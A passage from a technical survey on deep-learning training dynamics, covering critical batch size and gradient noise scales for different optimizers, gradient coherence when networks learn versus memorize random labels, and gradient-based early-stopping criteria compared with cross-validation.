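For each batch size, Aach and colleagues also found the number of examples needed to reach a given loss at the best learning rate. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which this number is 20% higher than for the smallest batch. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size for the GPTs and diffusion models and overestimated it for the classifiers. The 2018 results for image classifiers and autoencoders follow the same pattern, but the result for the language model does not.

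Aach and colleagues suggest that uneven curvature causes these errors. In text, a few tokens are very common and most are rare, and this imbalance is known to make the curvature uneven. Most configurations ran with only one random seed. A second seed for the classifiers left the noise scale almost unchanged but shifted the critical batch size by a small factor.

### What counts as a critical batch size

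Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the critical batch size. Two of them can be compared using the 2018 hyperbola, which implies that training at batch size B takes 1 + B/B_crit times the minimum number of examples, where B_crit is the critical batch size as defined in 2018.

| Definition | Used by | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs twice the minimum number of examples | McCandlish and colleagues | B_crit |
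| Training needs 20% more examples than with small batches | Aach and colleagues | about 0.2 × B_crit |
| Loss stays within 0.01 of smaller batches after 2 billion tokens | *Critical Batch Size Revisited* | no fixed multiple |

The 20% rule comes from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2025). Aach and colleagues repeated their comparison with cut-offs of 10%, 30% and 50%. For the classifiers, the noise scale was too high at 10% and 30% but about right at 50%. For the GPTs and diffusion models, it was too low at every cut-off, though the error was smaller at stricter cut-offs. The overestimate for classifiers is therefore largely due to how the critical batch size is defined, unlike the underestimate for generative models. Aach and colleagues equate their 50% cut-off with the 2018 definition, but that definition allows 100% more examples.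 According to the hyperbola, using it would double the critical batch size relative to the 50% cut-off, which could make the noise scale too low for the classifiers as well.

The OLMo criterion does not count extra examples. Aach and colleagues think it comes closer to the largest batch size at which training still works, which is larger than a critical batch size based on efficiency. This helps explain why the gap is so much wider for OLMo than for their GPTs.

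The definitions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also seem to disagree about the noise scale, which does not depend on the cut-off. Well-tuned GPTs ended training with noise scales of 500,000 to a million tokens. A value at least a hundred times below OLMo's 17 million tokens would be 170,000 or less. A lower learning rate raises the noise scale, so the learning rate may explain the difference. The team last measured OLMo 1B's noise scale about a fifth of the way through its original 4-trillion-token training run, when the learning rate was still high. The GPTs' learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak within 20 billion tokens. Neither study tested this explanation.

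Another disagreement concerns model size. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. When they increased the training data in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of the number of weights, or about 3.5-fold over that range. When every model had the same amount of data, the exponent was 0.087, an increase of about 26%. Training a single model for longer also raised the critical batch size, so the amount of data mattered much more than model size.

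When models of different sizes trained on the same amount of data, the target loss fell from 3.37 for the smallest to 3.06 for the largest, yet the critical batch size hardly changed. When a single model trained for longer, a similar fall in loss came with a clear increase in the critical batch size. These results do not fit easily with the idea that the noise scale and the critical batch size depend mainly on the loss. Anyone transferring a batch size from a small model to a large one therefore has to decide whether to match the loss or the amount of data, and the two choices can lead to different batch sizes.

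### Noise as the optimizer sees it

The useful batch size depends on the optimizer, even though B_simple is the same for every optimizer at a given set of weights. Muon, a newer optimizer, sets the singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to about 1, so that the gradient has roughly the same strength in all of its principal directions. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) compared Muon with AdamW on a language model with 320 million weights. Muon reached a lower loss at every batch size, and its lead grew with the batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) also reports an advantage for Muon at large batch sizes, on an NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights.

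The simplest case of the mismatch is signSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same distance. Adam without its running averages does the same. Suppose one weight has a true gradient of 100 and a per-example standard deviation of 100, while 10,000 other weights each have a true gradient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10. The large gradient supplies 99% of |G|², and B_simple is only 100. But signSGD gives that weight no more influence than any other, and the other weights need batches of about 10,000 examples before their signal matches their noise.

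Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, derive a noise scale for this case:

B_sign = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (|G₁| + |G₂| + …)²

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th gradient entry for one example. In the example above, B_sign is 8,281. The formula comes from a lower bound on progress. To first order, a step of length η in every weight lowers the expected loss by at least

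η ( |G₁| + |G₂| + … − (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)/√B )

The noise term equals the signal term when B = B_sign. For a simplified version of Muon, sums of singular values replace the sums over individual weights.

With the best step size, the guaranteed progress is (1 − √(B_sign/B))² of the maximum when B is larger than B_sign. The guarantee is zero at B = B_sign, although actual progress can still be positive. Naganuma and colleagues therefore treat the ratio of batch size to noise scale as a setting to tune, and their language-model runs used batches 2.8 times the noise scale. Their method measures the noise every 100 steps from the differences between microbatches. The method can only increase the batch size, and it raises the learning rate in proportion to √B.

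The estimate can show that a batch is too small, but not by how much, because it uses the measured batch gradient in place of the true gradient G without subtracting the noise. If the measured gradient were pure Gaussian noise on eight devices, the estimated noise scale would be only about 1.5 times the current batch size, even though the true value would be infinite.

Naganuma and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens, using ten random seeds. The batch sizes below are in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The last column gives the median reduction in steps needed to match the constant-batch baseline's best loss, when the noise scale matches the optimizer. The baseline used batches of 256 sequences for signSGD and 64 for the other optimizers. Signum is signSGD with momentum.

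| Optimizer | Loss, 64 sequences | Loss, 256 sequences | Loss, batch follows B_simple | Loss, batch follows matched noise scale | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| signSGD | 4.139 | 3.936 | 3.891 | 3.840 | 23% |
| Signum | 3.374 | 3.446 | 3.384 | 3.371 | 67% |
| AdamW | 3.299 | 3.323 | 3.313 | 3.303 | 67% |
| Simplified Muon | 3.749 | 3.940 | 3.744 | 3.729 | 16% |
| Muon | 3.304 | 3.341 | 3.318 | 3.306 | 67% |

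The matched noise scale gave a lower loss than B_simple for all five optimizers, but for Signum, AdamW and Muon the difference was only about 0.01. Most of the savings at this scale seem to come from starting with small batches and increasing the batch size, which can also be done using B_simple.

The results were worse for a model with 1 billion weights. Compared with a constant batch of 256 sequences, the method saved 32% of the steps for signSGD and 12% for Signum. With AdamW, it never reached the constant batch's loss, ending at 2.802 against 2.770. Naganuma and colleagues did not report a result for Muon at this size. The formulas leave out running averages of gradients, which both AdamW and Muon use. They list this as an open problem.

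A single noise scale may be too crude for any optimizer. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, increased the batch size 16-fold partway through a language-model run with Muon and raised the learning rate fourfold. The loss was then higher than in a run that kept the small batch. They repeated the switch but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved of roughly 85 million directions. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. Much of the short-term increase in loss from the larger batch therefore came from about 0.001% of the directions. B_simple weights all directions equally, so it can miss a problem confined to so few.

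### Cheaper measurements from single examples

The usual estimate of the noise scale compares microbatches across devices, so it becomes imprecise with few devices and impossible with one. Gray and colleagues instead measure the squared length of each example's gradient. In a linear layer, they compute each example's gradient matrix separately, record its squared length, and then add the matrices to get the ordinary gradient. This takes little extra arithmetic, but moving the large matrices through memory can slow training.

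They avoid this overhead by measuring only the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a transformer and have far fewer weights than the rest of the network. Their program for these layers adds almost no time. In a language model with 111 million weights, the noise scale of the whole network was about 1.4 times that of the normalization layers, and the two rose and fell together. This 40% difference is small compared with the other errors in predicting a critical batch size.

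Gray and colleagues then increased the batch size linearly up to its usual value while training this model on 2.2 billion tokens. Over three seeds, the model reached the same loss in 18% less training time. The saving came from using fewer examples early in training, whereas OLMo's warmup saved steps by using larger batches later.

When Naganuma and colleagues measured the matched noise scales once every 100 steps, the version for sign-based optimizers added 0.3% or less to training time. The version for Muon added 14% for the small model and 40% for the model with 1 billion weights, where each measurement took about as long as 40 training steps.

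### Choosing a batch size for a current model

*LIBRA* (2026) reports that developers of large models still set batch sizes largely by hand. Llama 3's batch size grew from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens, DeepSeek-V3's from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences, and MiniMax-01's from 16 million to 128 million tokens in three doublings. These schedules fit the finding that useful batch sizes grow during training, but the noise scale would not have predicted the exact sizes.

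For a language model, a noise measurement is best treated as a rough lower bound on the useful batch size. If the noise scale is well above the current batch size, a larger batch will probably save many steps while using little extra data. But the OLMo results show that a batch can be far larger than the noise scale without being too large, so a cosine of 0.99 between two batch gradients is not enough reason to shrink the batch.

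Branching from a checkpoint gives a more direct answer. Eight branches of 2 billion tokens each would use about 2.7% of the data in a 600-billion-token run, and a smaller share of a longer one. The learning rate needs its own test at the new batch size. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) note in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that the critical batch size does not determine the learning rate, and they had to adjust the square-root rule slightly in their tuning runs. Dang and colleagues tried 216 combinations of scaling rules for a language model trained with Muon, and the best rule changed with the target batch size.

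## Gradient agreement when labels are real and when they are random

A large enough neural network can memorize randomly assigned labels for every image in its training set, but its accuracy on new images is then no better than chance. The same network classifies new images well when trained the same way on correct labels. Batch gradients usually agree more when the labels are correct, but some networks also reach substantial agreement on random labels, so a developer can't rely on agreement alone, without held-out data, to tell learning from memorizing.

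### The coherent gradients hypothesis

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed an explanation of why gradient descent learns general patterns when it could simply memorize. Suppose that the gradients of two examples, a and b, each consist of two perpendicular parts of equal length. One part, c, is the same for both examples, and the other, u_a or u_b, is peculiar to one of them. Their sum is

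g_a + g_b = u_a + 2c + u_b

The shared part is twice as strong as either of the others, and with 1,000 such examples it would be 1,000 times as strong. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it mostly learns what the examples have in common. Removing one of the 1,000 examples would barely weaken the shared part but would eliminate the part specific to that example. Weight changes that don't depend on any single example should also work for new examples.

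If gradients agree less when labels are random, random labels should slow learning. When m gradients of equal length are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum is m times that of one gradient. When they are identical, it is m² times as large, so the loss falls m times faster than in the perpendicular case. Chatterjee tested this by training a network with one hidden layer on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, in batches of 100. He shuffled the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. The network eventually fitted all five versions perfectly, but it took longer with more noise and learned the correctly labeled images before the mislabeled ones.

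Learning speed is only indirect evidence about gradients, so Chatterjee also measured how much the correctly labeled and mislabeled images each contributed to the fall in loss, using 400 examples and 600 of the network's weights. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the correctly labeled images contributed more at first and the mislabeled ones more later. With 75% shuffled, the mislabeled images contributed more throughout because there were so many of them. Per image, the correctly labeled ones contributed more over the first ten steps, but Chatterjee judged the difference only somewhat significant.

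Later work found better evidence that learning speed depends on what examples share. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, sorted the ImageNet photographs by how reliably a ResNet-50 image classifier learned them early in training. The photographs learned early had more similar gradients than those learned late, but they did not appear to be easier in themselves. When the researchers trained a network on one photograph at a time, the early ones took 43 steps on average and the late ones 41, a difference that was not statistically significant.

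### Removing the directions that few examples support

In a stronger test of the hypothesis, Chatterjee changed the training method. For each weight, the new method clips the most extreme of the 100 gradient values in a batch at both ends, a procedure called winsorizing. Suppose that one example has a gradient of 5 for a weight and the other 99 have a gradient of zero, while all 100 have a gradient of 0.05 for another weight. Both averages are 0.05. Clipping the two largest and two smallest values reduces the first average to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

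On MNIST, clipping two or more values at each end kept training accuracy from rising above the share of correct labels, so the network no longer memorized much of the noise. Stronger clipping also made the correct labels harder to fit, and accuracy sometimes fell again later in training.

Clipping needs a separate gradient for every example, which takes too much computation for large networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski used a version that needs less computation for ResNet-50. They computed the gradients of three microbatches of 256 images and updated each weight with the median of its three gradient values. For comparison, they trained the same network with the average of the three.

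| Training images | Gap between training and test accuracy, average | Gap, median |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 47.15 points | 43.34 points |
| Half photographs, half random pixels | 77.13 points | 25.90 points |

With the mixed images, the network trained with median gradients learned the photographs but not the noise. When every image consisted of random pixels, it learned nothing, while the network trained with average gradients memorized the whole set. This is strong evidence that memorization in these networks relied on gradients from few examples.

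This result is weaker evidence that removing such gradients improves predictions. With averaging, the network fitted the mixed training set almost perfectly, so a gap of 77 points between training and test accuracy implies a test accuracy of about 23%. With the median, training accuracy stayed below 50%, which implies a test accuracy of at most 24%. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the network did not fit the noise. On ordinary photographs, the median could have raised test accuracy by about four points at most.

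The median also doesn't work well for every kind of gradient noise. If the three values differ only by normally distributed noise, their median has about 35% more variance than their average. The method works when a few examples have a large gradient for a weight and most have a gradient of zero, a pattern that a cosine over the whole gradient can't detect.

### Measuring coherence across a dataset

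To compare real and random data directly, Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how well the gradients of m single examples add up. Their measure, m-coherence, is

C = |g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m|² / ( |g₁|² + |g₂|² + … + |g_m|² )

C equals m if all the gradients are identical, 1 if they are all perpendicular, and 0 if they cancel out. It is roughly the number of examples whose loss falls when training takes a small step on one example, counting that example itself.

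Their toy problem has four training examples and a model with six weights. Each example has one input of its own and one input that all four share, so the gradients are proportional to

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

Their sum is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 4), with a squared length of 20. The squared lengths of the four gradients add up to 8, so C = 20/8 = 2.5. Gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared input and 0.2 on each private one. The model then predicts −0.8 for an unseen fifth example whose correct answer is −1. Without the shared input, the gradients are perpendicular and C = 1. The model still fits the four examples perfectly, but predicts 0 for the fifth.

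Converting C into agreement between batches takes two steps. Removing each example's product with itself gives the agreement between single examples:

ρ₁ = (C − 1) / (m − 1)

For the toy problem this is 1.5/3 = 0.5, which matches the cosine between any two of the four gradients. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the agreement between batches of B examples is Bρ₁ / (1 + (B − 1)ρ₁).

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and, separately, on images of random pixels, using batches of 4,096. They measured coherence (C) in samples of 50,000 images. On photographs, C started near 1, rose to about 40 in the first few passes through the data, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and returned to about 1 at the end. On random pixels, it usually stayed below 5. Both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. Chatterjee and Zielinski also trained AlexNet, an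 older image classifier, on the same kinds of data.

| Network and images | C in a sample of 50,000 | Agreement, batches of 100 | Agreement, batches of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs, peak | about 40 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, photographs, while the loss falls | about 20 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, random pixels | usually below 5 | below 0.01 | below 0.25 |
| AlexNet, random pixels, peak | about 40 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

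Gradient agreement peaked at the same level when AlexNet memorized pure noise as when ResNet-50 learned to recognize photographs. AlexNet's own peak on photographs was more than twice as high as on noise and came much earlier. A developer can therefore use gradient agreement to tell real data from random data by comparing runs of the same network on both, but no single threshold works for every network.

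A preliminary 2020 paper by Chatterjee and Zielinski reported much higher figures, with coherence rising into the hundreds even when labels were fully random. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of its batch. To get separate gradients, the researchers replaced each batch's statistics with running averages. They later found that these averages lag when the loss changes quickly, producing "highly inflated" values. The 2022 measurements avoid this problem by starting from ordinary batch gradients and applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse. The figures in the hundreds are unreliable, but coherence can still rise well above 1 in AlexNet, which has no batch normalization, even when the network learns nothing useful that generalizes. The 2020 paper, as quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*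 (2022), concluded that the connection between alignment and generalization "is complicated".

### Why memorizing networks can show agreement

A network's coherence is the average of its layers' coherences, weighted by each layer's share of the squared gradient length. When AlexNet was trained on random pixels, the first layer had a coherence of about 1, so each image pushed its weights in a different direction. The upper layers were about as coherent as in training on photographs. If the first layer had a tenth of the squared gradient length and the other layers had a coherence of 44, the average would be about 40 and would not show the memorization in the first layer.

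Chatterjee and Zielinski explain the agreement in the upper layers with a network of two hidden neurons. Suppose the lower layer has memorized the training set, so that one of its neurons responds positively to every example labeled 1 and negatively to every example labeled −1. All the examples then push the weight above that neuron in the same direction. On their random dataset of four examples, the lower layer has a coherence of 1 and the upper layer has a coherence of 4, the maximum. We therefore can't tell from an upper layer's gradients whether the features it receives are general or memorized.

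Checking each layer separately would have exposed the memorization in AlexNet, but memorization does not always happen in the first layer. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* studied networks trained on real images with random labels and data augmentation, which shows the network altered versions of each image. The last layers memorized the labels, while the earlier layers learned useful features. Real images share structure even when their labels are random, so random pixels are the stricter test of whether gradients agree only when there is something general to learn.

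Agreement also depends on the stage of training. In the first few steps, a badly initialized network can improve its predictions on every example at once, for instance by becoming less confident. For AlexNet on random pixels, training on one example then helped thousands of others. A coherence of 2,000 in a sample of 50,000 gives an agreement of 0.81 between batches of 100. This agreement reflects learning that generalizes, because the test loss falls along with the training loss, but the network has learned nothing about which image belongs to which class.

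Late in training, coherence falls on both real and random data. If only a fraction p of the examples still have a gradient because the network has fitted the rest, ρ₁ falls to p times its previous value. Fitting 90% of the examples can therefore lower the agreement between batches of 100 from 0.07 to less than 0.01, even if the remaining gradients are as similar as before. This helps explain why the noise scale grows during training. A fall in agreement may mean that the network has finished learning, finished memorizing, or moved from one to the other.

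Chatterjee and Zielinski also prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss. The bound contains a factor of √(1 − C/m), so it tightens as coherence rises. At the ResNet-50 peak, C/m is 0.0008, which makes the factor only 0.04% smaller than it would be with no coherence. They call the bound extremely loose and useful only for qualitative purposes.

### Comparing training examples with held-out examples

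The inner product of two training gradients predicts how a step affects another example that has already helped shape the weights, not how it affects held-out data. In the two-neuron network, a memorizing neuron responds strongly to all the training examples, but its response to a new one stays near its initial value because no training example has changed the relevant weight. The training gradients for the weight above the neuron agree perfectly, but a step along them hardly changes the loss on the new example.

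In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) measured both kinds of pairs, as well as pairs of held-out examples. Stiffness is the cosine between two examples' gradients, or the sign of their inner product, averaged over pairs. The team trained several networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They usually compared about 500 images for datasets with ten classes and about 3,000 for CIFAR-100.

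Early in training on Fashion-MNIST, a gradient step on one image lowered the loss mostly on images of the same class. Stiffness between classes then rose as the network learned features that several classes share. On CIFAR-100, stiffness was higher between related classes, although the training labels didn't indicate which classes were related. Once the networks began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero, even within a class.

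All three kinds of pairs gave very similar results, which Fort and colleagues took as a sign that all three relate to generalization. But they trained on real datasets with meaningful labels, where learning and memorizing are hard to separate, so the results do not show that training pairs would still match the others on random labels. Pairs of held-out examples are also no substitute for measuring whether training helps on held-out data, because they only measure whether a step on held-out data would help on other held-out data.

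The fall to zero also needs careful interpretation, because a cosine gives every example the same influence, however short its gradient is. Near the end of training, the network fits many examples almost perfectly, so their gradients are tiny. These examples can dominate the average cosine while contributing almost nothing to the updates. For this reason, Chatterjee and Zielinski prefer to average the inner products and squared lengths before dividing.

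Noise also makes a raw cosine between training and held-out gradients hard to interpret. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) corrects for it when comparing language-model gradients across datasets. The method divides the average cosine between two datasets by the geometric mean of the average cosines within each. Applied to training and held-out batches of equal size, the correction is

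cosine of G_train with G_new ≈ (cosine between training and held-out batches) / √(ρ_train · ρ_new)

If the cosine is 0.05 between training batches and 0.03 between held-out batches, a cosine of 0.03 between a training batch and a held-out batch corresponds to about 0.77 between the true gradients. A cosine of 0.003 corresponds to about 0.08, which means training steps have nearly stopped helping on new data. Without the correction, both raw cosines would look like noise. All three measurements need averaging over many batches.

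Anyone with held-out data can also measure the held-out loss, which takes less compute and includes the effects of curvature and step size. The gradient comparison is more useful for finding which layers or classes still benefit from training.

### Confusion and the signal-to-noise ratio of each weight

*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (Sankararaman, De and colleagues, 2020) uses another measure of agreement, gradient confusion, to study training speed. Gradient confusion depends on the most negative inner product between the gradients of any two examples. The paper proves that when confusion is low, stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate converges quickly to a region close to a solution. With standard initial weights, wider networks have less confusion and deeper ones have more. But perpendicular gradients have no confusion, so a network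 that memorizes every example separately can have none either.

Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, calculate a separate ratio for each weight. The signal-to-noise ratio r is the squared mean of the weight's gradient over examples, divided by its variance. Their main result is that higher ratios during training go with a smaller gap between training and test loss. The reason is easiest to see for a single weight and n training examples. A step along the average training gradient lowers the expected training loss in proportion to the squared mean plus the variance divided by n, but lowers the expected test loss only in proportion to the squared mean. The ratio of test improvement to training improvement is therefore

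nr / (1 + nr)

With 50,000 examples, the test loss falls 83% as much as the training loss when r = 0.0001, and 33% as much when r = 0.00001. For one weight, this ratio is also the agreement between two independent batches the size of the training set. The calculation assumes that training and test gradients have the same distribution. Chatterjee and Zielinski note that experiments by both teams show this assumption failing later in training, so the calculation is least reliable once a network may have started to memorize.

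### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the idea that shared directions matter, but they do not show that alignment proves generalization. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) compares each example's gradient with the network's weights instead of with other gradients. On ordinary tasks, coherent alignment went with good generalization. With completely random CIFAR-10 labels, alignment rose sharply as the network began to memorize, then decayed, while validation accuracy stayed at chance. The full alignment curve had a different shape from the one in ordinary training, but a high or rising value alone would have been misleading.

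*Memorization in image classification* (2026) found positive interactions between memorized examples even when the inputs were random pixels, so such interactions don't require the images to have anything in common. Networks with different initial weights memorized the same random labels but behaved quite differently on new inputs. Training a network twice and comparing the two versions' predictions on new data may therefore reveal memorization that isn't apparent from the gradients.

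*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by how accurately a network can predict random labels attached to its training images. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with an established score of how much a network depends on having seen a particular example. The paper takes this as support for the view that reducing memorization and improving generalization are not directly linked.

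The order in which networks learn is also less helpful for choosing when to stop training than the MNIST experiments suggest. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks on cat and dog images with some of the labels randomized. Among the larger networks, the deeper ones reached their lowest average test error only after they had fitted all the random labels, so stopping them at the first sign of memorization would have made their predictions worse.

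## Using disagreement between batches to stop training early

Early stopping means ending training when a network predicts new data best, before it fits the peculiarities of its training examples. Developers usually find this point by setting aside labeled data as a validation set and stopping when the loss on it starts to rise. This works well with plenty of clean data. When data is scarce, setting some aside removes examples the network needs for training, and a small validation set gives a noisy estimate of the loss on new data. Mislabeled examples also make the validation loss unreliable. Several researchers have therefore tried to detect overfitting from the training gradients alone.

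### Gradient disparity

Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, consider a single training step that could use either of two batches, leading to weights w₁ or w₂. The generalization penalty on batch 2 is its loss at w₁ minus its loss at w₂, which is what batch 2 loses because training used the other batch. To first order, this is η g₂·(g₂ − g₁). Adding the corresponding penalty on batch 1 gives

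total penalty ≈ η |g₁ − g₂|²

Gradient disparity is the distance |g₁ − g₂| between the gradients of two batches. If it stays large, each step mostly fits the network to features peculiar to one batch, which Forouzesh and Thiran take as a sign of memorization.

Their main argument avoids the first-order approximation. It adds random noise with standard deviation τ to every weight after the step and derives a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee for randomized models that holds with high probability. For two batches of B examples, with the penalty measured in classification errors, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

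expected total penalty ≤ 2 √( ( η²|g₁ − g₂|²/τ² + 2 ln(2B/δ) ) / (B − 2) )

The bound rises with the gradient disparity, but it is too loose to predict the penalty. With batches of 128 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.74 even when the two gradients are identical and the expected penalty is zero. The proof also assumes that the weights after a step on one batch are independent of the other batch, which is no longer true once training repeats data.

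Forouzesh and Thiran compute the gradients of five training batches and average the ten distances between each pair of gradients. They stop training when this average has risen in five epochs (passes through the data). One version of the rule counts all rises since the start, and the other requires five in a row.

### Why the distance is not a cosine

The true gradient is part of both g₁ and g₂, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For independent batches, only noise remains:

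E|g₁ − g₂|² = 2 tr(Σ)/B

A hypothetical example shows how differently the distance and the cosine behave:

| Stage of training | Signal, \|G\|² | Noise, tr(Σ)/B | Cosine between batches | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Only the signal has shrunk | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Signal and noise have both shrunk | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The distance doesn't change when the signal almost disappears, but it falls when the gradients shrink and agree as well as before.

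Forouzesh and Thiran also tried using the variance of the batch gradients to decide when to stop, and got exactly the same results as with gradient disparity. They conjectured that variance is the dominant term in the disparity. In fact, the average squared distance between batch gradients, taken over all pairs, is exactly twice their sample variance.

This also weakens one of their arguments for using only training data. Across 220 settings, the distance between two training batches had a correlation of 0.957 with the distance between a training batch and a validation batch. Both distances include noise from a training batch, so they could be correlated even if neither showed whether the network was overfitting.

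Gradients usually shrink as the loss falls, which can hide an increase in relative noise. Forouzesh and Thiran therefore divide the losses in each batch by their standard deviation before computing the distance between batch gradients. For a VGG-11 image classifier trained on 12,800 CIFAR-10 images, the rescaled distance had a correlation of 0.91 with the test loss. The correlation was 0.79 when the gradients were divided by their standard deviation instead.

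The rescaling removes the effect of multiplying all the losses by a constant, but it doesn't compare the noise with the signal or fully remove the effect of gradient size. Many networks contain normalization layers, which cancel any change in the overall scale of the weights just before them. Halving those weights leaves all predictions and losses the same but doubles the gradient with respect to them, and so doubles their contribution to the rescaled distance. In the four settings that Forouzesh and Thiran checked, the length of the weight vector grew by at most 1%, so this probably had little effect on their results. It matters more in training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights.

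### Results against cross-validation

The comparison method was k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and trains k networks, each with a different part held out for validation. Five-fold cross-validation takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, while gradient disparity adds only five batch gradients per epoch. The results below use five folds for the small datasets and ten for the mislabeled ones. Training stopped after the signal had risen five times, not necessarily in a row.

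| Training data | Network | Accuracy, cross-validation | Accuracy, gradient disparity | Test loss, cross-validation | Test loss, gradient disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 MNIST images | AlexNet | 62.6% | 79.1% | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| 1,280 CIFAR-10 images | VGG-13 | 36.0% | 37.0% | 1.85 | 1.79 |
| Small part of CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 6.8% | 10.0% | 4.25 | 4.06 |
| MNIST, half the labels random | AlexNet | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
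| CIFAR-10, half the labels random | VGG-13 | 34.9% | 37.0% | 2.13 | 2.52 |
| 1,280 CIFAR-100 images, half the labels random | ResNet-18 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 5.02 | 4.46 |

Gradient disparity gave equal or better accuracy in every row, though it gave a higher test loss on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images. Part of the advantage comes from training on all the data, since each cross-validation network trains on only 80% or 90% of it. On the small datasets, Forouzesh and Thiran found that both signals identified a good time to stop and that the difference came from the extra data. On the mislabeled datasets, they retrained a network on all the data and stopped it at the epoch chosen by cross-validation. This gave 35.4% on CIFAR-10, so the extra data explained only about a quarter of the gain there.

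The large gap on 256 MNIST images depends heavily on how many rises are required before training stops. Across several values between 1 and 25, the best accuracy was 84.8% for cross-validation and 87.3% for gradient disparity. With a single rise, gradient disparity did worse than cross-validation, at 30.2% against 41.2%.

The same problem affects their medical example, a set of 1,130 knee scans. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For detecting abnormal knees, the network scored 72.7% when gradient disparity decided when to stop and 71.0% when cross-validation did. Requiring five rises in a row before stopping increased these scores to 88.1% and 87.4%, so the stopping threshold mattered far more than the choice of signal.

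### The evidence-based criterion

Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, compare the gradient with the noise expected from a finite dataset. Suppose that the true gradient over the whole population is zero. The gradient for weight k, averaged over N training examples, will still have a variance of σₖ²/N, where σₖ² is its variance for one example. Their evidence-based criterion stops training when

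(N/D) × ( g₁²/σ₁² + g₂²/σ₂² + … + g_D²/σ_D² ) < 1

Here gₖ is the measured gradient for weight k, and D is the number of weights. The left side is the average squared gradient in units of its expected noise. When this value is below 1, the gradient is smaller than chance alone would typically produce, so the rule treats it as uninformative about new data.

When training uses batches, the batch size B replaces N, which makes the test much weaker. If the variances are known exactly, the left side averages

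1 + B × (average of Gₖ²/σₖ² over the weights)

over independent batches. This can't fall below 1, however little signal remains. Only random variation, errors in the estimated variances or the small correction for drawing without replacement can trigger the rule. If all weights are equally noisy, the average is 1/(1 − ρ), so an agreement of 0.03 gives 1.03.

The criterion still worked reasonably well in small experiments. With 200 breast-cancer records, a validation set of 60 gave no stopping point because its loss fell throughout training. With the criterion, the model could train on all 200 records, and it reached a lower test loss than at any point in the run with a validation set. On MNIST, where Mahsereci and colleagues could set aside 10,000 images for validation, the criterion stopped full-batch training slightly too early, with a test loss of 0.120 against 0.091. With batches of 128,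 it matched or beat the validation set at three learning rates.

The rule assumes that training passes through a better solution before reaching the minimum of the training loss. It stopped training too early on synthetic problems whose starting weights made overfitting impossible.

Mahsereci and colleagues also applied the test to each weight separately and froze the weights that failed it. By the end of training on MNIST, about half the weights no longer changed, yet the test loss was similar. *GradES* (2025) similarly freezes a weight matrix during transformer fine-tuning once its gradient changes by less than a threshold. This made training 1.57 to 7.22 times as fast and raised average accuracy on language tasks by 1.2%.

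### Stopping on the cosine

Forouzesh and Thiran also tested the cosine between batch gradients, stopping training when it had fallen five times. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified.

| Training data and network | Cosine | Evidence-based criterion | Five-fold cross-validation | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AlexNet | 18.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
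| MNIST, half the labels random, AlexNet | 35.7% | 24.6% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 61.8% | 51.6% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, half the labels random, ResNet-18 | 75.4% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% |

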